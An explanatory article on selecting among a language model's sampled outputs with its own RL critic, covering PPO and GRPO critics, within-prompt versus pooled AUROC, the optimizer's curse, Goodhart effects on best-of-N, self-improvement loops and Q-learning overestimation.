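# Choosing among a model's outputs with its own value estimates

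## Policies, value estimates and best-of-N selection

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts and receives a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The model that acts is called the *policy*. A robot's policy outputs movements, and a language model's policy outputs text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many training methods also fit a second function, the *critic*, which predicts how much reward the policy will go on to collect. The critic is meant to make training steadier, but an engineer can also keep it after training, sample several outputs from the policy, run the critic on each, and select the output with the highest prediction.

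### Values, advantages and critics

Take a language model that works through a maths problem and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. The *return* is the total reward over the attempt, here just that 1 or 0. The *state* is the text so far, meaning the problem plus whatever the model has written, and the *action* is the next token. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, gives the standard definitions for a policy $\pi$:

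- $V^\pi(s)$, the value of a state, is the expected return if the policy starts in $s$ and acts from there on.
- $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the value of an action, is the expected return if action $a$ comes first in $s$ and the policy acts from there on.
- $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, the advantage, is how much better $a$ is than what the policy does on average in $s$.

When the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, the expected return is a probability, so $V$ of a half-written solution is the chance that it ends correctly. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, estimate that chance directly by running the policy many times from the same half-written solution and calculating the share of continuations that succeed.

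Suppose the next step is to expand a bracket. Three times in four the model expands it correctly, and from there it reaches the right answer 80% of the time. The other quarter of the time it drops a minus sign and never reaches the right answer. If we treat the whole step as one action, $Q$ is 0.8 for the correct expansion and 0 for the error, and $V$ before the step is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The advantages are +0.2 and −0.6. Their average, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, is zero, as it always is for advantages.

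For text, estimating $V$ is usually enough. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so when all the reward comes at the end, $Q$ of a token is $V$ of the text with that token added. We cannot predict as exactly where a movement will leave a robot, so critics that choose between robot actions usually take the action as an input and estimate $Q$.

The true $V$ and $Q$ are unknown, and a critic is a neural network that approximates one of them. The simplest way to train a critic is to have the policy make an attempt, then adjust the critic to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the outcome. Each outcome is either 1 or 0, but the prediction with the smallest squared error over many attempts is the average outcome, which is the success rate. Other methods use the critic's own later predictions in the training target, which is known as bootstrapping.

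A complete answer is either right or wrong, so a perfect critic would give it a score of exactly 1 or 0. A score of 0.7 on a finished solution reflects the critic's uncertainty about whether it is correct, since the policy has nothing left to generate. In best-of-N selection over whole answers, the critic therefore checks whether each one is correct.

### PPO produces a critic and GRPO does not

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, is the best-known method that trains a critic alongside a language model. Each round begins with the policy generating responses and receiving rewards. PPO then estimates an advantage for every token. In the plainest setting this is the final reward minus the critic's value for the text before that token, so success from a state worth 0.6 gives +0.4, while success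 from a state worth 0.95 gives only +0.05. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the rest. To keep each step small, PPO looks at the ratio $\rho$ of a token's new probability to its old one and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Once a helpful change in probability exceeds 20%, pushing it further earns nothing. The critic gets its own update on the same batch.

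The critic doubles the training compute in a standard PPO pipeline, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). The paper counts four large models in the pipeline: the policy, the critic, a reward model, and a frozen reference copy that limits how far the policy drifts. Only the policy and the critic are trainable. Yet Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, observed that most people deploy only the policy and leave the critic's weights unsaved or unreleased.

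Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without a critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage from the group's rewards:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of four attempts succeed, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so GRPO gives every token of a correct attempt +1 and every token of an incorrect one −1. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO needs several responses per prompt and cannot distinguish between tokens within a response, whereas a critic can grade individual tokens from a single response. The difference matters more for selection, because GRPO computes the group mean from known rewards and so produces nothing that could score a new answer.

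Whether there is a critic to reuse therefore depends on which training method the developer used. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO. Developers said that critics took up memory, added complexity and gave unreliable value estimates. Interest in critics has since returned, as tasks grow longer and each attempt takes more compute. In the paper's more than 1,200 training runs, PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, but GRPO often matched or beat it as the batches grew.

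### The selection rule

Best-of-N draws $N$ candidates $y_1, \dots, y_N$ from the policy for one prompt $x$, computes a score $s(x, y_i)$ for each, and returns the highest-scoring candidate. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) credits the standard form to Cobbe and colleagues, who generated many solutions to each maths problem and ranked them with a learned verifier. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but the score determines whether a correct one is returned.

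Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 pick the same candidate as 0.09, 0.05 and 0.04, so a critic whose scores are all ten times too low still selects the same response. Weighted voting also depends on the relative sizes of the scores, because it adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five responses to one question, four of which agree on the same wrong answer. The correct response scores 2 and each wrong one scores 1. The wrong answer wins the vote by 4 to 2, even though the correct response is ranked first and best-of-N would have returned it.

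A critic for text estimates a value at every token, so ranking whole answers requires reducing those values to a single score. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) ranked solutions with a PPO critic and found that averaging its values over each solution worked better than taking the value at the last token.

### Which scores count as the policy's own

To count as the policy's own estimate, a score must come either from a critic trained on the outcomes of the policy or of the data the policy imitates, or from the policy's own network after it has been trained to judge.

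A *value head* is a small output layer on the policy's network. In its simplest form, it multiplies the network's internal representation of the text, $h$, by a vector of weights, $w$, to give $V(s) = w^\top h$. The tool-using model in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) has a slightly larger value head, with two layers, trained to match the final reward. This value head needed a warm-up phase because its early, nearly random updates otherwise damaged the layers it shared with the policy.

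A separate critic avoids the interference but requires a second network. *T1* (2026), a system for long tasks in a computer terminal, trains a full-size critic with the same architecture as the policy, but with a single-number output in place of the layer that predicts words. Schulman and colleagues also used separate networks for the policy and critic in their simulated-robot comparisons.

An engineer can also train a critic after training the policy. Sareen and colleagues trained a separate verifier on the logged solutions and correctness labels from a reinforcement learning run. In robotics, a critic can learn from the recorded outcomes of the demonstrations that the policy imitates.

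Finally, the policy can learn to judge its own solutions. RL$^V$, the main method of Sareen and colleagues, trains one language model simultaneously to solve problems and to answer "Is this solution correct?" about the solutions it has produced, with the training reward determining the right answer. At selection time, a solution's score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". Asking the same question of a policy that hasn't been trained to judge solutions is a borderline case, because the estimate still comes from the policy's own network but hasn't been trained against outcomes.

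External scorers include a test suite that runs the candidate program, a different language model acting as judge, and a reward model trained on human preferences. Besta and colleagues distinguish a reward model from a critic. A reward model usually scores a finished response and stays frozen while the policy trains. A critic predicts the expected return from every partial response, and training keeps updating it because the expected return changes whenever the policy does. When the training reward comes from a reward model, the critic predicts that model's score, so it can inherit the reward model's faults and add its own.

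Two other common selectors use neither an external scorer nor a value estimate. Majority voting returns the most frequent final answer. Likelihood selection returns the response that is most probable under the policy. *REWIND* (2026), for example, includes a baseline that samples ten responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. This average measures how typical a response is of the policy and is defined without reference to reward, so a fluent, typical response can score highly and still be wrong.

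### The appeal and the worry

Reusing a critic is attractive partly because it requires no new labels, since the rewards collected during training already serve that purpose. Liu and colleagues also argue that a PPO critic is trained on partial outputs, whereas people often steer text generation with classifiers that never learned to judge incomplete text. They add that the critic matches the particular policy it was trained with. A half-finished proof has a higher value for a strong model that would complete it than for a weak one that would fail to, and a generic scorer can't reflect that difference. Liu and colleagues used the critic mainly to guide a tree search during generation, a method they call PPO-MCTS, but they also ran plain best-of-N with it, choosing among 50 continuations in one task and 20 in another.

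Any fitted critic scores some outputs too high and others too low. Choosing the output with the highest score favors those scored too high, so a mediocre answer with an inflated score is more likely to win than an equally mediocre one scored too low. The winner's score therefore tends to be too high, especially when there are more candidates or the critic's errors are larger. Without an external scorer, there is no independent score to check it against.

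### Ranking attempts at the same prompt

A critic can also look accurate and still be useless for selection if it predicts perfectly how hard each problem is but uses no information from the attempt. Zhou and colleagues describe such a score on two questions with ten responses each. Nine responses to the easy question are correct and all ten score 1, while one response to the hard question is correct and all ten score 0.

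A common measure of such scores is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn correct response outscores a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting half. Pooling all twenty responses gives 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. The correct response scores higher in 81 pairs, lower in 1 and the same in 18, for an AUROC of 0.9, which most people would call good. Within each question, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, so best-of-10 with this score picks at random. It is right 90% of the time on the easy question and 10% on the hard one, the same as taking a single response. A score that ranked correct responses above incorrect ones within each question would get both right every time.

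Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts this in general form:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same problem (18 of 100 in the example). Any score that depends on the problem alone has a within-problem AUROC of exactly one half. And if a test set contains only one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, so even a superb pooled figure carries no information about selection. Bulut shows how much this can matter with probes, small classifiers that predict success from a language model's internal activations. These are not critics, though a value head reads the same kind of input. A reconstruction of one published probe, applied after only four tokens, scored 0.849 on pooled data and 0.496 within problems. That is very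 early in an attempt, and Bulut leaves open that later activations carry more.

This confusion is especially likely with critics because PPO trains them to predict how difficult a prompt is. The value before the first token is, by definition, the policy's expected return on that prompt. *S3AC* (2026) compared these initial values from a 35-billion-parameter critic with the average returns of independent attempts and found that the two were correlated across prompts. This makes the critic a good baseline for training but doesn't help with best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same prompt.

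Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested best-of-N selection with an external scorer, GPT-5 acting as judge. Landesberg splits each score into an average for the prompt and a deviation for the candidate, and only the deviation can affect which candidate wins. The same arithmetic applies to critics, since it depends only on the scores. Over 5,000 prompts with four candidates each, the judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at 0.27 within prompts. Selection by the judge captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice, and it found the best candidate 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so two thirds of the comparisons between candidates were ties. A value head outputs a continuous number and would seldom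 tie exactly, but a tiny difference between two scores helps only if the better candidate has the higher score.

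## What taking the maximum does to estimation errors

Suppose a critic scores three answers to one prompt. Each answer has a true value of 0, and each score is that value plus a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Best-of-3 returns the answer with the largest error, which averages about 0.85. The critic's score for any particular answer is right on average, but its score for the winning answer is about 0.85 too high on average.

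The same thing happens when the true values differ. Let $v_i$ be the true value of candidate $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its score, and suppose that each score is right on average, so $E[\hat v_i] = v_i$. Then

$$E\big[\max_i \hat v_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i E[\hat v_i] \;=\; \max_i v_i \;\ge\; E[v_{\text{winner}}].$$

The first inequality holds because the highest score is never lower than the score of the truly best candidate. It is strict whenever the errors can change which candidate comes first. The last inequality holds because no candidate is better than the best one. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the first step from Jensen's inequality, since the maximum is a convex function. The argument doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a policy's own critic as well as to a reward model or a customer survey. The other derivations below also depend only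 on how scores relate to true values, but the experiments used scorers other than a policy's own critic.

Berman and colleagues study randomized experiments in which a company launches the best-performing version of a product, but their breakdown of the error also applies to best-of-N. Suppose the winner scores 0.9 but is really worth 0.6, while the best candidate in the batch is worth 0.7. The score is 0.3 above the winner's true value and 0.2 above the best value available. The difference between these two gaps, 0.1, is the *regret*, the quality lost by choosing the wrong candidate. If the critic picks the best candidate, regret is zero no matter how inflated the score is.

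Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that decision analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if all their estimates are unbiased. Harrison and March had already written about "postdecision surprises" in a 1984 article, and Muehlhauser (2011) uses their term in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. A closely related effect in auctions is the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

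The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because errors then less often change which option is chosen. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper gives figures for three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The average disappointment is 0.85 when the true values are equal. When they are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, it is 0.21, and the best option is chosen 92% of the time. The original paper reported 0.22 and 0.05 for those last two averages because of a mistake in the simulation.

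### Normal errors inflate the score, but selection still helps

In best-of-N, the true values also vary, because the policy samples the candidates at random. Suppose that for one prompt the true values are normally distributed with standard deviation $s_v$, and that the critic adds an independent normal error with standard deviation $s_e$. The scores then have standard deviation $\sqrt{s_v^2 + s_e^2}$.

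Let $k_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give the approximation $(0.2069 \ln \ln N + 0.942)^4$, which shows how slowly it grows. Measured from the prompt's average, the winner's score is on average

$$k_N \sqrt{s_v^2 + s_e^2}.$$

Only part of that is real. The share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences is $s_v^2/(s_v^2+s_e^2)$, and with normal distributions we should expect exactly that share of any candidate's lead to be real. The winner's true value is therefore on average

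$$k_N \, \frac{s_v^2}{\sqrt{s_v^2 + s_e^2}}.$$

With $s_v = s_e = 1$ and 16 candidates, the winner's score averages 2.50 and its true value averages 1.25, so half of the apparent improvement is error. Selection still helps a great deal, because a single random sample would average 0. With 64 candidates the true value rises to about 1.7, and under these assumptions more candidates always help. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) likewise distinguishes the curse, which is an over-optimistic estimate of what the choice will deliver, from the choice itself, which can be sensible.

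A perfect critic would reach $k_N s_v$, or 1.77 for 16 candidates, so the noisy critic gets 71% of the possible gain. That fraction equals the correlation between scores and true values for the same prompt, regardless of $N$. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge came fairly close to this relationship, with 21% of the possible gain at a within-prompt correlation of 0.27.

When a critic is more reliable on some candidates than on others, taking the maximum favours candidates with large errors. A commenter on Muehlhauser's article illustrates this with ten boxes of coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label therefore gets 45 coins instead of 50. Similarly,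 if a critic is least reliable on unusual outputs, best-of-N will pick unusual outputs too often.

### Calibration on ordinary samples doesn't prevent the bias

The derivation assumed that the score is right on average *given the true value*. Training a critic to minimize squared error instead pushes its score toward the average outcome *given the text*. If the score matched that average exactly for each prompt, there would be no overestimation. In the example with normal errors, such a critic would halve the distance between each candidate's score and the prompt's average. It would pick the same winner, and its score of 1.25 would be right on average.

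Ordinary training would already remove the curse if the critic were calibrated separately for each prompt, meaning that 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 on that prompt are correct. Calibration on a pool of many prompts is a much weaker condition. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the policy solves the easy ones 90% of the time and the hard ones 10% of the time. The critic gives 90% of correct answers a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. It gives 10% of wrong answers a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. This critic is perfectly calibrated over the whole pool, since 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are correct.

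If we now sample 64 answers to each problem and return one with the top score, that score is almost always 0.9, because nearly every problem, hard or easy, has some answer at 0.9. On easy problems the returned answer is correct 99% of the time. On hard problems half of the high-scoring answers are wrong, so it is correct 50% of the time. Overall accuracy is about 74%, up from 50% without selection but below the 90% that the scores imply. In ordinary samples a score of 0.9 was good evidence that an answer was correct, partly because it usually came from an easy problem, and after selection it no longer does.

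Systematic errors cause the same problem outside language models. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines studies that choose decisions with a fitted model of outcomes and then use a fitted model to estimate how good those decisions are. In its simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no assignment could beat a random one by construction, but the standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60%.

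Bastani and colleagues also prove that accuracy on held-out data, good calibration and separate models for choosing and evaluating can all fail to prevent this. Separate models work when the errors are pure noise, because the second model's noise is independent of the choice. They fail when both models share a bias that is small on the training data but large on the decisions the optimizer selects. A second critic trained on the same policy's outputs could fail the same way.

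### When more candidates make the answer worse

True quality can fall as $N$ grows only if the outputs the critic scores highest are worse than those it scores merely high. Rare scoring errors are enough to cause this. Suppose that a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and that the critic ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, except that 1 answer in 200 contains an error that makes the critic score it above all other answers. Best-of-N returns one of these flawed answers whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.995^N$. It returns a correct answer when the batch contains at least one correct answer and no flawed one.

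| Candidates | Flawed answer wins | Best-of-N is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 4 | 2% | 58% |
| 16 | 8% | 90% |
| 64 | 27% | 73% |
| 512 | 92% | 8% |

Accuracy peaks at 17 candidates, and by 512 it is well below the 20% accuracy of a single unselected attempt. Yet this critic scores very well on the usual measures. Even its within-prompt AUROC, at 0.994, gives almost no indication of this decline.

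AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while best-of-N with many candidates uses only the very top. If all the answers that the policy might give to a prompt are ranked by score, from position 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, the winner falls below position $u$ only if all $N$ candidates do, which has probability $u^N$. Half of all winners therefore come from the top 16% of answers when $N$ is 4, the top 1% when $N$ is 64, and the top 0.14% when $N$ is 512. A test on a thousand ordinary samples would include only one or two answers from that last group, too few to show much about whether they are good.

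Selection can also lose its benefit when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error, and keeps only the outputs that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the kept outputs returns to the average without selection. This happens because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error rather than a high true value. The result carries over to best-of-N, because drawing more candidates amounts to raising the threshold.

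Errors that are independent of the candidate can't make the selected output worse on average than a random sample, however heavy their tails, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. For best-of-N to do worse than no selection, as it does at N = 512 in the table, the critic has to overrate bad outputs more than good ones.

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimize it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find that when the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal fades very slowly as selection gets stricter. When the errors follow a power law, the correlation can turn negative. They also construct a worst case in which the true value of the selected outputs falls without limit, even though the error averages zero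 and has the same variance at every level of true value.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. When the two are jointly normal, it finds that the expected true value keeps rising even as its correlation with the score goes to zero. With a particular heavy-tailed error whose distribution depends on the true value, the expected true value instead falls to zero, the worst possible outcome in that setup.

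How much of this applies to a critic depends partly on the range of its scores. If the scores are probabilities, no error can exceed 1, so heavy tails are impossible. But the flawed answers in the table can be chosen without large errors, because they only have to score slightly higher than the best correct answer.

### How often quality can turn as N grows

In the table, accuracy rises and then falls. Could it rise again with even more candidates? Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a theorem that says no. It concerns a family of selection methods with a single strength setting, such as $N$, and has three conditions:

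- Stronger selection shifts probability towards higher scores: for any two strengths, the ratio of the stronger method's density to the weaker one's increases with the score. (The paper calls this strict total positivity of order 2.)
- The derivative of the log density with respect to the strength setting is continuous in the score and increases with it.
- The true reward is bounded and non-negative.

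By the theorem, the average true reward then follows one of four patterns: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Best-of-N meets the first two conditions. The winner's position in the ranking has density $N u^{N-1}$, and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to $N$ is $1/N + \ln u$, which increases with $u$. Khalaf and colleagues also observed the rise followed by a fall in experiments with external reward models.

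As stated, however, the theorem is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers in the bottom half of the critic's ranking and for those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 for all others. This reward is bounded and non-negative. The average after selection is $0.5^N + 0.99^N - 0.9^N$, which falls from 0.59 for one candidate to 0.37 for 3, rises to 0.71 for 25, and falls again to 0.37 for 100, so it has two turning points. The proof uses a classical result about how often an average can change sign, but that result applies only to a fixed function, and the function in the proof changes with $N$.

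For best-of-N, the conclusion does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as we move up the critic's ranking. The example in the table meets this condition, since the answers go from wrong to correct to flawed. A critic with several blind spots might not meet it, and then we couldn't infer from a fall in quality at one value of $N$ what happens at larger values.

### How far best-of-N moves the policy's outputs

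Selection makes some outputs more likely than they were under the policy. The usual measure of the size of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the outputs after selection, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that for best-of-N it is at most

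$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The formula comes from the density $N u^{N-1}$. The average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$ over winners is $\log N + (N-1)\,E[\log u]$, and $E[\log u]$ is $-1/N$. The bound grows slowly, from about 0.6 for 4 candidates to 1.8 for 16, 3.2 for 64 and 5.2 for 512. Many people take this as a sign that best-of-N changes the model's output distribution only slightly.

But the bound depends only on $N$, so it is the same for a perfect critic and for the flawed one in the table. With 512 candidates, the perfect critic would be right almost every time and the flawed one 8% of the time. The bound limits how concentrated the outputs can become, whether or not they concentrate on good ones.

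To bound the harm, we also need to know how common bad outputs are. If a fraction $p$ of the policy's outputs has some serious fault, the winner can have that fault only if at least one candidate does, so the chance of a faulty winner is at most $1-(1-p)^N$, which is at most $Np$. This holds however bad the critic is. For a fault that occurs once in a million samples, best-of-64 can raise the rate to at most 64 in a million. For a fault that occurs once in 200 samples, the bound is weak at 64 candidates (about 27%) and nearly useless at 512 (about 92%).

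### The same bias in repeated selection

Some systems, unlike best-of-N, choose repeatedly and build on each winner. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured what happens to the scores. In their main experiments, Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model received the current instruction and four of its failures, and wrote four new versions. The system tested these on a small set of questions, which stayed the same every round, and kept the best version if it beat the current instruction. There is no critic; the score is accuracy on those questions, so its errors come from the small number of questions. A separate set of 600 questions gave a much better estimate of true accuracy.

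Their formula for the bias is the normal one derived above plus an error that all the candidates share. If the current instruction scored low by chance on these particular questions, every rewrite looks better by the same amount. This shared error can't change which rewrite scores highest, but it changes how large the gain appears. A critic's error in estimating a prompt's difficulty is likewise shared by all the candidates.

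In a preregistered study, the final score exceeded accuracy on the separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. With 16 questions, the formula, adjusted for the requirement that a rewrite beat the current instruction, predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points for changes accepted in the first round. The measured average was 9.1, though the prediction was several points off on individual tasks.

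The bias persisted when there was little real improvement left to find. Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that was already good. In the four runs they had planned for each task, with 16 questions, the average reported gains were 12.5 points on a question-classification task and 14.1 on sorting banking queries. Actual accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and didn't change on the second. They found the same problem in GEPA, a published prompt-optimization method. When GEPA started from its own best program, with 16 validation questions, the reported gains were 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

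The bias appears even with a single candidate per round, because accepting only changes that look better is a form of selection. Suppose a change makes things worse by one standard error. It will usually look worse, and the system will reject it. When the system accepts it, its measured effect is on average 1.53 standard errors too high.

In theory, a loop can get steadily worse while appearing to improve at every step. Hu and Tang prove this for the case where all rewrites are slightly and equally harmful and each round uses fresh questions. Which rewrites pass then depends only on noise, and having more candidates per round makes it more likely that one will pass. The evidence for an actual decline is weaker than the evidence for inflated scores. Most rewrites after the first round were harmful, but a loss on the banking task in early runs didn't replicate. In the preregistered runs with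 16 questions, accuracy on that task ended 0.6 points below the starting level, which is within the noise, while the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points.

Hu and Tang could reduce the error by adding questions, because each question gave an independent measurement of the same rewrite. Running a trained critic again on the same answer normally doesn't reduce the error, because the critic returns the same score.

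## How critics come to overestimate during training

Best-of-N takes a maximum over scores from a finished critic. Some training methods also put a maximum inside the critic's own target, so that selection bias becomes part of what the critic learns. The standard example is Q-learning. When action $a$ in state $s$ earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, Q-learning moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

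$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning takes the maximum because it estimates the value of acting as well as possible from $s'$ on. But the true values are unknown, so it takes the maximum over the critic's current estimates, which contain errors.

### How the bias travels backwards

Suppose a robot in state A can stop and collect 0.3, or move to state B for no immediate reward. B offers three actions, each truly worth 0. The critic estimates them at 0.5, −0.2 and −0.3, so its errors average zero. The target for moving to B uses the highest estimate, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, although the move is worth nothing. Fitting this target makes the critic less accurate and leads it to rank moving above stopping. In a state that leads to A, the target is then 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.41,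 when it should be 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

Earlier states can also add their own bias. If every state has three equally good actions and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, each maximum again adds 0.85 on average. The target is then 0.76 too high one step from the end and 1.45 too high two steps from the end, and the excess approaches 7.6 as the chain gets longer.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced failures of Q-learning with neural networks to this effect. They showed that if $n$ actions are equally good and the errors are independent and uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the target is too high on average by

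$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

As with the optimizer's curse, the overestimate shrinks as the actions' true values become more spread out. Overestimation should therefore be less of a problem in games, where few moves are good, than in navigation, where many movements are about equally good.

Small errors can make Q-learning fail on long tasks. In one worst-case calculation, it is expected to fail at any discount factor once the error bound $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.0094. The calculation assumes a path of 60 steps, with five actions at each step and a reward of 1 at the end. The same study also trained critics to steer a simulated robot to a goal. With one type of network, the estimates often exceeded the correct values by 10 or more, even though no return could be higher than 1.

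### Choosing with one critic and scoring with another

The bias arises because the same errors decide which action wins and what score it gets. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separated the two steps. The method trains two critics, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, on separate experience. When it updates $Q_A$, that critic chooses the next action and the other one scores it:

$$y_A = r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big).$$

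If the errors of $Q_B$ are independent of the choice and average zero, its score for the chosen action is right on average.

Van Hasselt tested this on roulette, where the player could make any of 170 bets or walk away with nothing. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents per dollar on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning with one common learning-rate schedule valued every bet at between \$22.63 and \$22.67. The overestimate was nearly the same for all bets, so it barely affected their order, but it made every bet look far better than walking away. Double Q-learning converged much more quickly and didn't underestimate the bets significantly.

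In other problems the estimate can be too low. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the first critic picks the worse one 20% of the time. The second critic's score for the chosen action then averages 0.8. This matches the chosen action's average value, but the Q-learning target should use the value of the best action, which is 1. In van Hasselt's other experiment, a small grid world, double Q-learning found clearly better policies than Q-learning, but its estimate of the starting state's value was not much closer to the true value.

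### Taking the minimum of two critics

A robot arm has too many possible movements to compare one by one. Actor-critic methods for such tasks often train a policy network, $\pi$, to output the movement with the highest estimated value, and use $Q(s',\pi(s'))$ in the target. Training the policy this way has much the same effect as including a maximum in the formula. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) that, under some assumptions, this also causes overestimation. They confirmed it on two simulated walking robots by comparing the critic's estimates with the returns of 1,000 episodes. They also warned of a feedback loop, in which the critic overestimates the value of a poor action and the next policy update makes that action more likely.

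Double Q-learning reduced the problem in their tests without removing it. The two critics learned from the same stored experience and appeared in each other's targets, so their errors weren't independent. The remedy was to use the lower of the two estimates:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

Taking the minimum of two critics makes underestimation likely. If both critics are right on average and have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum is 0.56 too low on average. If the standard deviation is 2, the minimum is 1.13 too low, so the target favours actions whose values the critics estimate more accurately. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger preferred underestimation to overestimation because a policy avoids actions that look bad and so doesn't spread their underestimates. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic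 Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a later variant that reduces the underestimation by mixing the minimum with the average of the two critics.

### When the data never contains the action

When the critic overrates an action in ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy tries it, and the lower-than-predicted return partly corrects the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recorded experience, so this correction can't happen. Computing the target may still require a value for an action never taken in the recorded state, so the critic has to extrapolate from other actions. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*. They can go in either direction, but maximization favours overestimates.

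To isolate the effect, they trained a standard actor-critic agent on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, using only data that another agent had collected. They built the data in three ways:

- **Final buffer:** another agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, to cover many situations. The offline agent learned from the full record.
- **Concurrent:** two agents trained side by side with the same algorithm on the same growing record, but only one of them acted.
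- **Imitation:** a trained expert supplied a million steps.

The offline agent did significantly worse than the agent that collected the data in all three cases. The concurrent experiment is the most informative, because both agents trained on identical data and differed only in which of them had collected it. The offline agent still did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other agent's stayed stable. With expert data, the offline agent soon switched to actions that the expert never took and failed to learn the task. The quality of the data didn't prevent this, because the data contained no examples of those actions going badly.

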